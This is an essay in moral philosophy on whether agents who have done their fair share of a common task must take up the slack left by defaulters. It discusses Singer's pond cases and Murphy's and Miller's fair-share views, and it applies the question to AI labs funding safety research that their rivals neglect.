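# The duty to do more than one's fair share when others default, and what it asks of a careful AI lab

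## The question and its terms

In moral philosophy, taking up the slack means doing more than one's fair share of a common task because others have not done theirs. Philosophers disagree about whether people have a duty to do this. The disagreement matters wherever many agents could prevent a harm together but some will not help, as in famine relief, refugee protection, cuts to greenhouse gas emissions, and the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by companies.

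The standard example is a rescue. Kugelberg and Stemplowska's survey chapter *Partial Compliance Theory* retells a case of Peter Singer's in which ten children are drowning in a pond and ten adults stand on the shore. Any one of the adults could rescue all the children, but suppose each ought to rescue one. Nine adults leave without rescuing anybody. What must the remaining adult do?

The pond example comes from *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972), an essay about famine in East Bengal. Singer imagined a passer-by who could save a drowning child by wading in and muddying his clothes, and asked whether his duty to do so would weaken if other people had also noticed the child and were doing nothing. With ten children and ten adults, the task can be divided, and there is a definite amount that each person ought to do.

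If every adult saves one child, everyone who has a duty carries it out, which philosophers call full compliance. Once nine adults walk off, there is partial compliance, because some of those who have a duty do not carry it out. An agent's fair share is what that agent would have to contribute if everyone who should contribute did so. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, and Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, both define it this way. At the pond, each adult's fair share is one child. Fair shares need not be equal, however. Finley describes three drowning children and two swimmers, one of whom can save two children as easily as the other can save one. The stronger swimmer ought to save two.

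The nine who leave are defaulters, agents who wrongly contribute less than their fair share. An adult who saves no children because he has a broken leg is not a defaulter, since he has done nothing wrong. Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out that "noncompliance" can also cover such innocent shortfalls, but they use it only for wrongful conduct unless they say otherwise. The adult who stays and saves at least one child is a complier. After she saves one, the nine children still in the water are the slack, the part of a shared task that defaulters leave undone. If she goes back for any of them, she is slack-taking.

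These situations fall under nonideal theory, the part of moral and political philosophy that deals with what people must do under partial compliance or other unfavourable conditions. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished it from ideal theory, which studies what justice requires when everyone or nearly everyone complies.

In *Taking up the slack?*, the political theorist David Miller (2013) describes the general pattern. Many agents share responsibility for averting a harm that they could avert together. That responsibility can be divided fairly, so that each agent knows what it must do. Some do their part, and others do not, though they could have. The agents may be states, as in Miller's examples of quotas for catching ocean fish and national targets for cutting emissions.

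In one of Finley's cases, Italy was in roughly the same position as the tenth adult. In 2013 a boat carrying around five hundred migrants from Libya sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa, and more than three hundred people died. Italy then ran a naval rescue programme, Mare Nostrum, which by Finley's account saved some two hundred thousand people in the year it operated. Because of the expense, Italy asked the rest of the European Union for help. The EU's border agency, Frontex, replaced the programme with one of its own, which critics faulted for putting border control ahead of rescue. Thousands of people still die or go missing on the crossing each year.

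### Three answers for the adult who stays

The remaining adult can do less than her fair share, exactly her fair share, or more.

Doing less makes little sense at Singer's pond, since the one adult who stays can save a child whatever the rest do. It would be a serious answer if it took all ten adults to pull out even one child, because once nine had left, the tenth could save no one. In *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, Valentini defends a similar answer about reforming unjust institutions. She argues that if a citizen can foresee that doing her fair share will be pointless because others will not do theirs, justice permits her to do nothing. The duty of justice therefore becomes less demanding as more people default. But Valentini thinks that a separate duty to help people in need still requires a great deal of the citizen.

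The philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen, Liam Murphy and David Miller give the middle answer: a complier owes only her fair share, whatever the others do. Stemplowska (2019), in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One’s Fair Share*, calls this the conservative view, since the duty stays as it was when the task first arose. In its simplest form, it requires the tenth adult to save only one child. According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska, Murphy and Miller both qualify the view. Murphy thinks that his principle may not apply to some special emergencies, though it would apply to emergencies that recur. Miller thinks that the adult has a humanitarian obligation to step in, even though justice does not require it. Horton reads Murphy more strictly. In his example, two passers-by, Jane and John, come upon two drowning children. Horton takes Murphy to hold that if John refuses to help, Jane need not save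 the second child.

Many others answer that the adult must do more. They include Singer and Richard Arneson, who, as consequentialists, judge acts by how good their outcomes are. Stemplowska gives the same answer but rejects consequentialism, and she says the answer does not depend on it. She counts Garrett Cullity, Anja Karnein and David Owen on the same side. These writers disagree about what changes when the nine default. Singer thinks the default changes only how much remains to be done, so the adult's duty would be the same if a fallen tree had kept the other nine from the shore. Finley accepts that the nine have treated the adult unfairly but holds that the adult must still take up at least some of the slack.

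"More" also leaves open how much more. Finley sets that question aside. Kugelberg and Stemplowska mention an intermediate position, identified and criticised by Victor Tadros, on which a complier may have to bear more than her fair share when others default, but less than she would if the same need had an innocent cause.

### Cost and unfairness

An adult who objects to saving all ten children might mean that ten rescues are too much to ask of anyone, because they would exhaust or endanger her and the duty to help strangers does not extend that far. This objection is about demandingness, or how much a moral view requires an agent to give up. Or she might mean that nine of the rescues were other people's responsibility, and that it is unfair to make her perform them. People who object to slack-taking often conflate these complaints, because when others default, those who remain usually have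 to give up more.

Simple cases show that either complaint can arise without the other. If a fallen tree keeps nine adults away, the tenth faces the same ten rescues, and the same burden, as if they had refused, but nobody has treated her unfairly. When John refuses to help Jane, a second rescue adds only a small burden, so Jane can hardly say that it is more than she can bear, though she can say that it was John's job.

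Suppose that each rescue takes one unit of effort and that nobody has a duty to put more than twelve units into helping strangers. All ten rescues fall within the limit, so the adult cannot object that they demand too much effort, but she can still object that the other adults should have made nine of them. If the limit is six, she may stop after the sixth child because of the effort alone, whether the other adults left or a tree blocked their way. The dispute about unfairness is over whether she may stop sooner because they left.

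Finley keeps to the question of fairness by considering duties that are clearly not too demanding. If a complier's fair share is less than the most the duty could require of her, other people's default can increase her burden. *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) addresses the familiar objection that utilitarianism asks too much. It likewise distinguishes the size of a sacrifice from the fairness of increasing it under partial compliance, and argues that critics of utilitarianism do not help their case by moving from one to the other.

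Philosophers disagree about whether "unfair" is the right word. Murphy argues that a principle requiring everyone to do as much good as they can raises no issue of fairness in the standard sense, because it makes the same demand of every agent. Horton replies that a moral principle can be unfair to everybody. He gives the example of a prison warden who promises a prisoner extra rations for a month of extra work, then demands another month when the first is over. The warden says he treats every prisoner this way, but that does not make his conduct fair, since he has broken an agreement with each of them. On this view, fairness requires an equitable division of a common burden among all who should contribute, so a principle that shifts the defaulters' part onto the compliers is unfair even if it applies to everyone alike.

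### Beneficence, harm and justice

The answer to the pond case may also depend on the kind of duty involved. Beneficence is the duty to benefit others or relieve their need, and the usual example is pulling a child out of a pond. On Murphy's account, as Kugelberg and Stemplowska describe it, beneficence is a duty of the whole group of people in a position to help, and each member owes a fair share of it.

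The duty not to harm others binds each person separately. Nobody owes merely a share of not poisoning the neighbours.

A duty of justice concerns what one person owes another. Valentini illustrates it with Jenny, who runs a food-delivery company for disabled people, and Carl, who has paid for its services and depends on them. Carl can demand his meals, and the state may force Jenny to deliver them. If Jenny instead meets Carl as a hungry stranger on a journey abroad, she would act wrongly by ignoring him, but her duty is one of beneficence. He cannot demand her help, and forcing her would be at least somewhat wrong. Miller similarly distinguishes duties of justice, which others may enforce, from humanitarian duties, which they may not. Stemplowska disagrees with him about which kind of duty taking up the slack is. Writing about states that take in refugees, she argues that this duty is always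 enforceable.

### The case of AI developers

Several companies develop similar advanced AI systems, which carry similar dangers. Safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or studying why it misbehaves, takes money, skilled staff and computing time, and it can delay a product. A careful lab is a developer that does at least its fair share of this work while some of its rivals do less than theirs. Its position resembles that of the adult who stays at the pond.

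Some of a lab's safety work protects people from that lab's own systems. This work falls largely under the duty not to harm, and rivals' conduct does not excuse a lab from it. Other work is a shared safety good, meaning that its benefit reaches well beyond the lab that pays for it. For example, if a lab devises a better way to detect a dangerous ability in a model and publishes the method, every developer can use it, including those that paid nothing towards it. When some companies underinvest, there are fewer of these goods than there would be under full compliance, and the shortfall is slack that a careful lab might take up.

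The lab has the same three options as the adult. It can cut its own safety work because its rivals have cut theirs, keep to the share it would owe if everyone contributed, or pay for some of what the others have neglected. Its situation is harder to judge, though. A simple count gives each adult at the pond a share of one child, but there is no such count for safety research. The lab also cannot do some of the neglected work, such as installing safeguards in a competitor's model. Competition is another difference. A woman who wades in ten times gets tired and wet but loses no ground to the people who left. A lab that pays for its rivals' neglected research has less to spend on its own products and may fall behind them.

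## Murphy and Miller: each agent owes only its fair share

L. Jonathan Cohen put forward the fair-share view in a 1981 article on famine, *Who is Starving Whom?* He asked whether moral responsibility for famine deaths falls on affluent people who give nothing to relief or on those who give a tithe, knowing that the others give nothing. According to DiGiovanni's *Against Collective Consequentialism* (2012), Cohen held only those who gave nothing responsible, on the ground that blaming those who tithed would weaken everyone's motive to give. DiGiovanni objects that the question leaves out an obvious answer, that both groups are responsible.

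Cohen divided a common task into duties, giving each person a part to carry out. Murphy, who developed the view much further, divided the sacrifices instead. On his version, when others default, someone who does her part may have to act differently, but she cannot be required to make a greater sacrifice.

### What Murphy thinks is wrong with doing the most good

Murphy's argument starts from the optimizing principle of beneficence, which he rejects. It tells each person to keep benefiting others until doing more would burden her as much as it would help them. In a world with much severe poverty, a well-off person who followed it would end up nearly as poor as the people she was helping.

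DiGiovanni distinguishes several objections to this principle. Some critics say it requires too much. Bernard Williams and Peter Railton argued that it estranges people from their friends and from the projects that give their lives meaning. It also leaves people hardly any choices. In an example of Murphy's, a student deciding between law school and graduate work in philosophy must choose law, and then the highest-paying firm that will hire her, so that she can give more away.

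Murphy agrees that nearly everyone finds these demands absurd, but he thinks the critics are wrong about why. Other moral views can be just as confining when circumstances are bad. An American parent with a chronically ill child and no health insurance may have to take whatever job pays most, because of a duty to that one child. If a murderous regime orders a man to cooperate, ordinary prohibitions on doing harm may leave him only two permissible choices, to flee or die. So the size of a demand alone does not show that a principle is mistaken.

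*Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (Murphy 2000) argues that the charge of excessive demands amounts to "little more than an affirmation of ...". Murphy distinguishes a principle's active demands, which are what it requires people to do, from its passive effects, which are how it affects people through what others do, or fail to do, in following it. People who complain that the optimizing principle demands too much normally count the active demands on the well-off, measured from what the well-off have now. But a milder principle also imposes burdens, and they fall on the people who go hungry because nobody had to help them. Anyone who leaves out those burdens has taken the present distribution of advantages as the proper starting point, and that distribution is part of what is in dispute.

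Murphy also doubts that anyone can say where a limit on demands should lie. According to Lambeth's *The Structure of the Duty of Beneficence* (2003), Murphy thinks that a limit which seemed right in ordinary times would look wrong if a catastrophe threatened many millions of lives, and that any picture of the room morality should leave for a person's own life will "just reflect our preexisting sense of the shape of a morally decent life". Lambeth disagrees. He would set the limit at the level where a person can stay alive, act as a rational agent and pursue the few commitments that matter most to her, and he believes that demands pushing people below this level explain most of the unease about the optimizing principle. If he is right, this limit protects a complier whatever other people do, and Murphy's explanation accounts for only part of the unease.

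Murphy thinks the optimizing principle is unfair in how it responds when others default. If all affluent people helped, none would have to give up very much. The demands become extreme because most people do not help, and the principle passes much of their share to the few who do. "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share," Murphy writes, in a passage that *Give Till It Hurts?* quotes.

### The compliance condition and the collective principle

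From this complaint Murphy draws a test for principles of beneficence, the compliance condition. A principle passes if it demands no more of a person under partial compliance than it would demand of her, in otherwise the same situation, if everyone complied from now on. Where S stands for the sacrifice that the principle requires of her, the condition is:

S (partial compliance) ≤ S (full compliance)

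The optimizing principle fails, because its demands on a complier rise as other people drop out.

Because the limit depends on compliance "from now on", a person works out hers by imagining that everybody begins to comply today, in a world that still has all the poverty left by earlier neglect. Past conduct does not count, so somebody who gave heavily between the ages of twenty and fifty gets no credit for it afterwards. DiGiovanni finds this arbitrary, and the choice of a starting time raises other problems.

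Murphy (1993), in *The demands of beneficence*, proposed this condition together with a principle that meets it, the Cooperative Principle of Beneficence. In the book of 2000 he calls it the collective principle and states it more fully, in wording that he admits is "horribly cumbersome". Lambeth quotes it. It begins just as the optimizing principle does: everyone must perform one of the acts open to her that has the best expected results for people's well-being, weighted so that some gains may count for more than others. Then come the exceptions for partial compliance:

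- The most that a person must sacrifice is the amount that would bring her expected well-being down to the level it would have, her situation being otherwise the same, if everyone complied from that point on.
- Among the acts that cost her no more than this, she must choose one with the best expected results. She may also choose any other act with results at least as good, whatever it costs her.
- Nobody has to impose a loss on another person if the loss would leave that person worse off than she would be under full compliance.

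Speight (2001), in a review of *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, quotes a plainer version, in which nobody has to give up so much that he ends up worse off than he would be if everyone complied, "but within that constraint he must do as much good as possible".

Suppose ten well-off people each have 150 units of well-being, and a hundred others need help that would be worth 30 units to each of them. Fifty are easy to reach, and helping one of them lowers the helper's well-being by half a unit. Helping one of the other fifty lowers it by a unit and a half. Helping everybody therefore means a total loss of 100 units, or 10 for each of the ten. Now suppose that nine of the ten default, and that the loss from helping each person does not rise for the tenth as she gives more.

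| Situation | Sacrifice by the tenth person | Her well-being afterwards | People helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten comply | 10 | 140 | 100 |
| Nine default, optimizing principle | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Nine default, collective principle | 10 | 140 | 20 |

The optimizing principle requires her to help all hundred people, because even in the hardest case she loses only a unit and a half and somebody gains thirty. The collective principle lets her stop at 140, the level she would have had if the others had done their part. Eighty people then go without help, and Murphy would have to reply that nine other people were supposed to help them.

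The last figure in the bottom row is twenty because the principle caps her sacrifice but not the amount of good she must do. Had everyone complied, she might have helped with five easy cases and five hard ones, ten people in all. Because the other nine have defaulted, most of the easy cases remain, and she must use her 10 units of sacrifice where they do the most good. She must therefore help twice as many people, but at no greater sacrifice. Full compliance, in Murphy's words, is "used merely to determine the required level of sacrifice", while the actual circumstances determine where that sacrifice should go. He considered and rejected a principle requiring each person to do whatever she would have done under full compliance, because when others don't do their part, that act may be pointless, like holding up one end of a stretcher when nobody holds the other, or even harmful.

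The simple inequality also needs a correction, since Murphy's text compares levels of well-being, and full compliance might benefit the tenth person as well as cost her something. Suppose it would cost her 10 units, as before, but other people's help would bring her 25. She would then stand at 165 if everyone complied. She now has 150, so she is already worse off than she would be under full compliance, and the principle requires no sacrifice from her. The simple inequality would still have allowed a demand of 10. The exact cap is the level she can now expect if she looks after only her own interests, minus the level she could expect under full compliance, or zero if the result is negative. Murphy believes that many people in the world are in that position and owe nothing under the principle, though Lambeth points out that a much larger proportion of affluent people would owe something.

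The size of the cap depends on how many people need help and how many others could give it. Tim Mulgan, whose objection DiGiovanni discusses, thinks a donor should not consult these facts. If 2,500 million people are starving rather than one million, an affluent woman's fair share is 2,500 times as large. If the number of affluent people grows by the same factor, her share shrinks by that factor. Neither change affects what her own money can do. DiGiovanni answers that the headcount is irrelevant only if fairness between helpers is irrelevant, and Murphy thinks fairness is relevant. This seems right, but a practical difficulty remains, because Murphy accepts that no one could consult the principle when deciding what to do. He offers it as a standard for judging motives and rules of thumb. Because people easily deceive themselves about their own share, Lambeth concludes that these rules should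 err on the side of giving too much.

### What the cap leaves alone

Morality can still be very demanding under the cap. Speight repeats an example in which a nuclear explosion will kill everyone, the agent included, unless he exposes himself to a lethal dose of radiation. The principle requires him to do so because he would die anyway and other people's compliance would not save him, so his sacrifice leaves him no worse off than he would be if everyone complied. Murphy objects to people having to give up more because others default, and nobody in this example has defaulted.

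The cap does not protect defaulters either. Under the third exception, nobody has to push another person below her full-compliance level. In the example of the ten, a stranger who could take 20 units from the complier and use them to help forty people has no duty to do so, because she is already at 140. But each of the nine defaulters still has 150, and the rule does not protect their top 10 units. If the stranger could take those and spend them well without great sacrifice, the principle can require him to. On Lambeth's account, the view's defenders must simply accept required theft of this sort. Murphy's principle can also require the complier to take from the defaulters, whereas the optimizing principle would require her to make up the shortfall herself.

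The collective principle does not cover the duty not to harm, and Lambeth uses an example to show why it cannot replace that duty. A very poor man has 10 units of well-being and would have 50 if everyone complied, so the principle requires no sacrifice of him. Now suppose he could gain by robbing and killing people. Refraining would be a sacrifice, so the principle taken alone lets him carry on until he has gained 40 units. Murphy does not dispute this reasoning and concludes that the principle could not plausibly be the whole of morality. One remedy is to add ordinary prohibitions on killing and stealing, but Murphy prefers a general rule against imposing sacrifices on other people that beneficence does not require of them. Either addition would forbid the man to rob and kill, however badly others have treated him.

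### Beneficence as a joint project

Murphy has to explain why beneficence in particular should have a limit that depends on what other people do. To do so, he distinguishes two kinds of moral principle. A rule against killing is agent-relative, meaning that it gives each person her own aim, that she should not kill, and other people's killings do not change that aim. A principle of beneficence is agent-neutral because it gives everyone the same aim, that people's lives should go better.

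Murphy thinks that people should see beneficence as something they do with others. Suppose the residents of a street each happen to want it clean. If one of them stops sweeping, the others have more litter to deal with, just as they would after a windy night. Now suppose the residents regard the sweeping as a job they do together. The man who stops has left his part of their job undone, and it is natural for the others to ask whose responsibility his stretch of pavement has become. On this view, default by other people differs from bad weather, even when both leave the same amount of need.

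Murphy would divide the work of a joint project by what he calls formal fairness, which allows an unequal division only where there is a good reason for one. Better achievement of the aim always counts as a good reason, so a strong swimmer may have to rescue more people than a weak one. If the division was fair under full compliance, Murphy says, there is reason to keep it when some members default, because under any other arrangement some members would be carrying responsibilities that properly belong to others.

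One objection is that formal fairness seems to undermine the cap. If the good of the needy can justify an unequal division when everyone complies, it should also be able to justify asking more of compliers when some default. Murphy replies that the cases differ because under partial compliance there is a better solution, which is for the defaulters to start complying, as they can at any moment. Reassigning their part treats them like a force of nature and gives up on them as responsible agents.

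Lambeth denies that the picture of a joint project has the consequence Murphy draws from it, since the members of a project might agree to treat a colleague's default exactly like an accident. He also denies the converse, because someone whose aim of helping others is purely individual can still care whether the shortfall came from a storm or from a neighbour's selfishness. He does not see how taking up the slack treats defaulters as forces of nature. A woman can save a child whom someone else abandoned while still blaming that person and pressing them to help.

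Lambeth also gives his own example. Bill and Maude are the only people able to teach a village about birth control, and their visas run out in a few weeks. Bill goes home to watch the ice hockey. Lambeth thinks many reasonable people will say that Maude must finish the work, even though Bill has behaved badly and it is unfair to her. He gives the compliance condition some weight, but only as one consideration among several, and he thinks the good of the needy will easily outweigh it.

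Murphy presented the picture as one plausible idea among several that support each other, and he said that none of his arguments alone was likely to convince a reader. The picture makes sense of the cap, because people who have taken on a job together expect limits on what they must do to make up for a member who shirks. But strangers who come across a famine have not taken on anything together, so Murphy gives little reason to see beneficence as a common job to a reader who does not already see it that way. The remark about forces of nature depends on the idea that the defaulters are still responsible for the part they left undone. David Miller defends that idea directly, without relying on any general principle about doing good.

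### Miller: responsibility stays with the defaulter

Miller, in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, begins with one rescuer and one victim. He holds that the rescuer has a duty of justice, so the victim has a right to be rescued and other people may use reasonable force to see that it happens. For example, if a strong swimmer idly watches somebody drown, a bystander who cannot swim may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea to make the swimmer act.

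Miller thinks a stranger can have this claim on a passer-by because the two are physically close. Normally, this means that the victim depends on that one person and that the two have met face to face. He adds that people assert a kind of authority over the space around them and should accept some responsibility for what happens there. Great need and the ability to relieve it with little sacrifice always give a person a reason to help, but on his account they create a duty of justice only if something connects this helper to this victim.

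When several possible rescuers are all close to the victim, closeness can't determine which of them must help. Miller therefore assigns the duty to the whole group, whose members must divide it fairly. They might draw straws, or divide the work without speaking, with one person taking the left oar, another the right, and a third pushing the boat out. Once it is clear who should do what, each has a duty of justice to do their part.

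In Miller's example, five people could help five victims, and a fair division gives one victim to each, but four of the five turn away. Miller denies that justice now requires the fifth to rescue all five victims, and he compares the case to a debt. Ben and Charles borrow Mary's car together and accidentally damage it, so each owes her half the cost of the repair. If Ben will not pay, Charles does not come to owe her Ben's half. Charles may have a good reason to pay it, perhaps because Mary should not suffer for her generosity. If she is partly disabled and relies on the car, he may even have a duty of friendship or charity to pay, though the debt is still Ben's.

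Critics reply that lives are at stake in the water case and only money in the garage case. Miller accepts the difference but denies that it shifts the duty. He argues that the importance of a right does not show who must protect it, and that nothing singles out the fifth rescuer as the one who must protect victims two to five.

An objector can ask why the four who refuse to help should count at all, since the fifth would have owed all five rescues if the others had never come to the beach. Miller answers that the four are choosing not to help, and are neither paralysed by fear nor unaware of the emergency. On his view, principles of justice tell people what to do on the assumption that others will follow the same principles. He thinks it would be odd if the presence of other people under the same requirement made no difference to what each must do. When others don't follow them, moral reasons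 other than justice come into play.

Miller thinks that once it is clear nobody else will act, the fifth rescuer has a very strong reason to go back in after his first rescue, provided the cost is not excessive, and often a humanitarian duty to do so. He compares this to a duty of gratitude. An ungrateful person is at fault, although the benefactor had no right to demand gratitude. Similarly, a rescuer who refuses to take up the slack can deserve blame, but nobody may force him to act, and the victims he leaves are wronged by those who walked away, not by him.

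Whether the fifth rescuer's duty counts as one of justice affects who may use force, who can complain and who must pay. Miller asks what would happen if victims two to five survived with injuries and wanted compensation. If the fifth rescuer had owed them the same duty of justice as the other four did, they would have as much reason to sue him as to sue the others. Miller finds that repugnant, since "saving them was the others' job, not mine".

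In Miller's clearest case, the rescue is plainly a lifeguard's job. A swimmer on a beach sees a bather in trouble and alerts the lifeguard, who says he will help once he has finished his beer and sandwich. The swimmer goes in himself. Miller thinks he had a humanitarian duty to do so, which arose only because the lifeguard failed. The swimmer would have had the right to force the lifeguard to act, if he were strong enough, and he can demand that the lifeguard pay any costs of the rescue. The lifeguard has neither right against him.

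The lifeguard case shows that the two men are in different positions, but it is weaker evidence that the swimmer's own duty was not one of justice. When someone guarantees a friend's loan and the friend does not pay, the bank can make the guarantor pay, and he can then recover the money from the friend. A right to repayment is therefore compatible with an enforceable duty to step in. Miller allows that some groups have a rule that each member must cover the others' debts, but he denies that people who happen to be standing on the same shore form such a group. His opponents can say that they do when lives are at stake, and the borrowed car example does not settle the question.

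A further difficulty arises when the group never divides the task. In another of Miller's cases a single bather is drowning, and Alice tries to get the bystanders to agree on who should go. She offers to do it herself if they choose her, but the others are indifferent or obstructive. Miller says that Alice has at least a strong moral reason to rescue the bather but no duty of justice, because that duty remains with the group. Miller can say that the group as a whole has wronged the bather, and that Alice may be at fault on humanitarian grounds if she leaves him to drown. Even so, the bather would have had a right against Alice if she had been alone, and he loses it because the other bystanders refused to cooperate.

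The two kinds of duty can also differ in how much they demand. Miller (2019) contrasts duties to prevent harm with duties to repair it in *Our Responsibilities to Refugees*, an essay on whether states owe refugees more than humanitarian help. Someone who carelessly breaks another person's Ming vase must make good the loss even if that is very expensive, but a purely humanitarian duty to prevent harm does not require unreasonable sacrifice. A complier who takes up the slack has not caused the need, so her duty ends when the sacrifice becomes unreasonable.

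### The last adult at the pond

Nine of the ten adults at Singer's pond have left, and the tenth has saved one child. Murphy and Miller agree that the nine are responsible for the children still in the water, but they disagree about whether the tenth may leave.

Lambeth discusses a case like Horton's, in which John refuses to help and leaves Jane with two drowning children. According to common sense, Jane must save both. Lambeth says that, on the face of it, Murphy's collective principle does not require this. Murphy concedes that his principle does not fit common-sense reactions to rescue cases, but he does not think the mismatch refutes it, and he allows that it may not apply in special emergencies.

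DiGiovanni offers Murphy a partial defense. Suppose that the remaining adult has already ruined her shoes by wading in for one child, and that she would lose nothing more by rescuing a second. She would be no worse off than if the stranger had stayed, so the principle requires the second rescue. But if she can reach the second child only by putting an expensive watch under water, she would be worse off than under full compliance. DiGiovanni concludes that Murphy's principle does not require her to go, and he thinks this is reason enough to reject the principle.

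That conclusion considers the pond in isolation, but the principle sets the adult's cap by her expected well-being if everybody complied with beneficence from now on, and full compliance includes relieving poverty everywhere. If doing her part in all of that would reduce her well-being by 10 units and each rescue reduces it by half a unit, she could save all ten children and stay well within her cap. The principle would then require her to save them, unless the same sacrifice could achieve more elsewhere. Read literally, it lets a rich adult leave children in the pond only when her other giving will use up her cap and do at least as much good. That is less shocking than permission to stop after one child, but it makes her duty to the second child depend on facts about global poverty, which few people watching the child go under would think relevant.

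On Murphy's view, if she has reached her cap, she does nothing wrong by leaving, and anything more she does is generosity. He also prefers an additional rule against imposing sacrifices that beneficence does not require, and under that rule a bystander may not force her to go on. The bystander may sometimes have to take from the nine what they failed to give.

Miller holds that the swimmer can be blamed for leaving even after she has done everything justice requires, if the remaining rescues would not be too burdensome. The children still have no claim against her. Miller is unsure whether a non-swimmer on the beach, having tried and failed to get the lifeguard to act, may force her back into the water. Humanitarian duties are not normally enforceable, but Miller thinks there may be exceptions when acting takes very little and the benefit is very great. Saving one more child when her clothes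 are already wet closely fits that description.

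## Singer: default by others changes only the facts

Singer, unlike Murphy and Miller, thinks the tenth adult must save nine more children from the pond for the same reason she had to save the first, which is that they are drowning and she can save them. On his view, other people's default affects her duty only by changing how much help is still needed.

### The strong principle and the moderate one

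Singer was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. By his figures, keeping them alive for a year would cost £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million.

Singer assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and then proposes a strong and a moderate version of a principle about preventing bad things. Under the strong version, people who can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance" ought to do so. Under the moderate version, which later writers often call the weak one, they ought to prevent something very bad if they can do it without sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer counts doing something wrong in itself as a sacrifice, along with the helper's own losses, so a person who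 believes that killing is wrong in itself can accept the strong principle without concluding that she must kill one stranger to save another.

Both principles require a passer-by to pull a child out of a pond even if his clothes get muddy. They differ on how much he must give to famine relief. The strong principle requires him to give until a further gift would cause him or his dependants as much suffering as it relieved, and Singer accepts that this would leave him living almost as a Bengali refugee does. This is close to the optimizing principle that Murphy rejects, but Singer requires people only to prevent what is bad, not to promote what is good. If no serious suffering remained, his principle would require little of anyone, while the optimizing principle would still require people to make others better off.

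The moderate principle may stop short of that point, since reducing a family to such a level is arguably itself significantly bad. Singer leaves this open because he thinks the strong principle is correct. He offers the moderate one to show how much follows even from a premise he expects nearly everyone to grant. A person who buys new clothes to look well dressed could wear his old ones and send the money to Bengal without giving up anything significant, so he acts wrongly if he does not. Singer says that if everyone lived by the moderate principle, the consumer society would slow down and perhaps disappear.

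Neither principle gives weight to distance, or to whether the helper is the only person who could act or one of millions. According to *Cohen on Responsibility Notes for September 6–8*, a set of class notes, Cohen agreed with Singer that people are responsible for preventing deaths from famine, but he objected to the second omission because he thought both principles should take account of what other people should do. Singer does take account of what other people will do, and he uses this to answer the argument about £5.

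### If everyone gave £5

Singer sets out an argument that I have no obligation to give more than £5 to the Bengal Relief Fund. Its premises are that £5 from each person in my position would allow the fund to feed, house and treat all the refugees, and that I have no reason to give more than anyone else in the same circumstances.

Singer accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows. The first premise is hypothetical, so it can support only the hypothetical conclusion that if everyone gave £5, I would have no obligation to give more. In fact most people will not give £5, so the fund will fall short and a further gift will relieve suffering that would otherwise continue. On Singer's figures, a year's help costs about £50 per refugee, so a second £5 would support one person for about five weeks, whether or not other people ought to have given it.

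This defeats the argument as stated, but a defender of fair shares can repair it. The second premise could mean that people in the same circumstances have the same obligations. Singer agrees with that, since he thinks everybody who sees the fund falling short ought to give more than £5. The premise could also mean that nobody has to give up more than she would if everyone gave. Murphy's compliance condition is a premise of this second kind, and the conclusion follows if the argument uses it. Singer has shown that the defender needs such a premise, and the dispute is then about whether it is true.

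Singer also considers the objection that if everyone decides to give as much as possible because few others are giving, the fund will receive more than it can use and some of the sacrifice will be pointless. He replies that this can happen only if people are mistaken about what others are doing. Someone who gives late can see how much is still needed and owes no more than that, and someone who expects others to give owes less than if she were giving alone. So on his view a helper owes more when others give less.

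The fair-share view has trouble with the first half of that claim. Stemplowska, developing an idea of Victor Tadros's, imagines ten drowning children and ten adults who each owe one rescue. One adult saves all ten children with no noticeable sacrifice. If what each adult owes does not depend on what the others do, the remaining nine each still owe a rescue, though no children are left in the water. A defender would naturally answer that a duty lapses once nobody can carry it out. Stemplowska thinks a defender who says this concedes the point, because the duty then depends on what remains to be done.

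That seems too quick. In Miller's example of the borrowed car, Charles would owe Mary nothing if a stranger paid for the whole repair. It does not follow that he owes her more when Ben refuses to pay, because a duty can shrink when the need shrinks without growing when the need grows. The example also does not count against Murphy, who sets a maximum on what each person must sacrifice and lets the circumstances determine how she uses that sacrifice.

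### Fifty children

Singer's original pond case is a poor test of the fair-share view. It involves a single drowning child, whom a passer-by ought to save even though other people are doing nothing. Nobody there has yet done a fair share, and a passer-by who walks on does less than his. The dispute begins when someone has done her part and there is still more to do.

Singer gave that case in The New York Times Magazine's *What should a billionaire give* (2006), much of which appears in Progressive Economics' *Philanthropy and the super-rich*. Fifty children have fallen into a shallow pond near fifty adults having a picnic, and half the adults don't help because they would rather stay clean and dry. If each of the others stops after one rescue, twenty-five children drown, though they could all be saved if each rescuer waded in once more. Singer grants that the rescuers may be furious with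 the adults who don't help, but says their anger "is not a reason for letting the children die".

In the same essay he shows how small a fair share of famine relief would be. He proposes a scale of donations for the richest tenth of American families, rising from a tenth of income to a third, which he thought unlikely to cause anyone significant hardship. It would raise $404 billion a year, or $808 billion if extended to other rich countries. A United Nations task force had put the 2006 cost of meeting the organisation's development goals at $121 billion, about 15 per cent of the larger sum. An American family on $132,000, the average income in the lowest band, would give $13,200 on this scale. If everyone on the scale contributed in proportion, about $2,000 from that family would be enough, and a fair-share theorist would let the family stop there even when most others gave nothing.

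Singer thinks it is wrong to stop at one's fair share, but he does not think people should always say so. In his view, those who do nothing deserve strong condemnation. Whether to criticise people who do only their fair share depends on what the criticism would achieve, because a standard that looks too demanding might discourage them from giving even that much.

Singer is closer to Miller than the pond example suggests. In a note to the 1972 article, Singer says that by "obligation" he means only what a person ought to do. Miller agrees that a rescuer often ought to go back in and denies only that this is a duty of justice, a question outside Singer's argument. Singer disagrees more sharply with Murphy, who holds that a person who has reached her cap does nothing wrong by leaving.

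### The departing adults and the fallen tree

Kugelberg and Stemplowska call the general view behind Singer's answer the "makes-no-difference view". On this view, the remaining adult has the same duty whether the other nine chose to walk away or could not help because a fallen tree blocked their path.

On Singer's view, the absence of nine other helpers greatly affects what the tenth must do, but the reason for their absence does not.

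The view follows directly from act-consequentialism, which holds that people must always do whatever has the best outcome. With ten adults on the shore, the best outcome is that all ten children are saved, and the best way to achieve it is for each adult to save one. When only one adult is left, the best outcome may still be that all ten are saved, in which case she must save them all.

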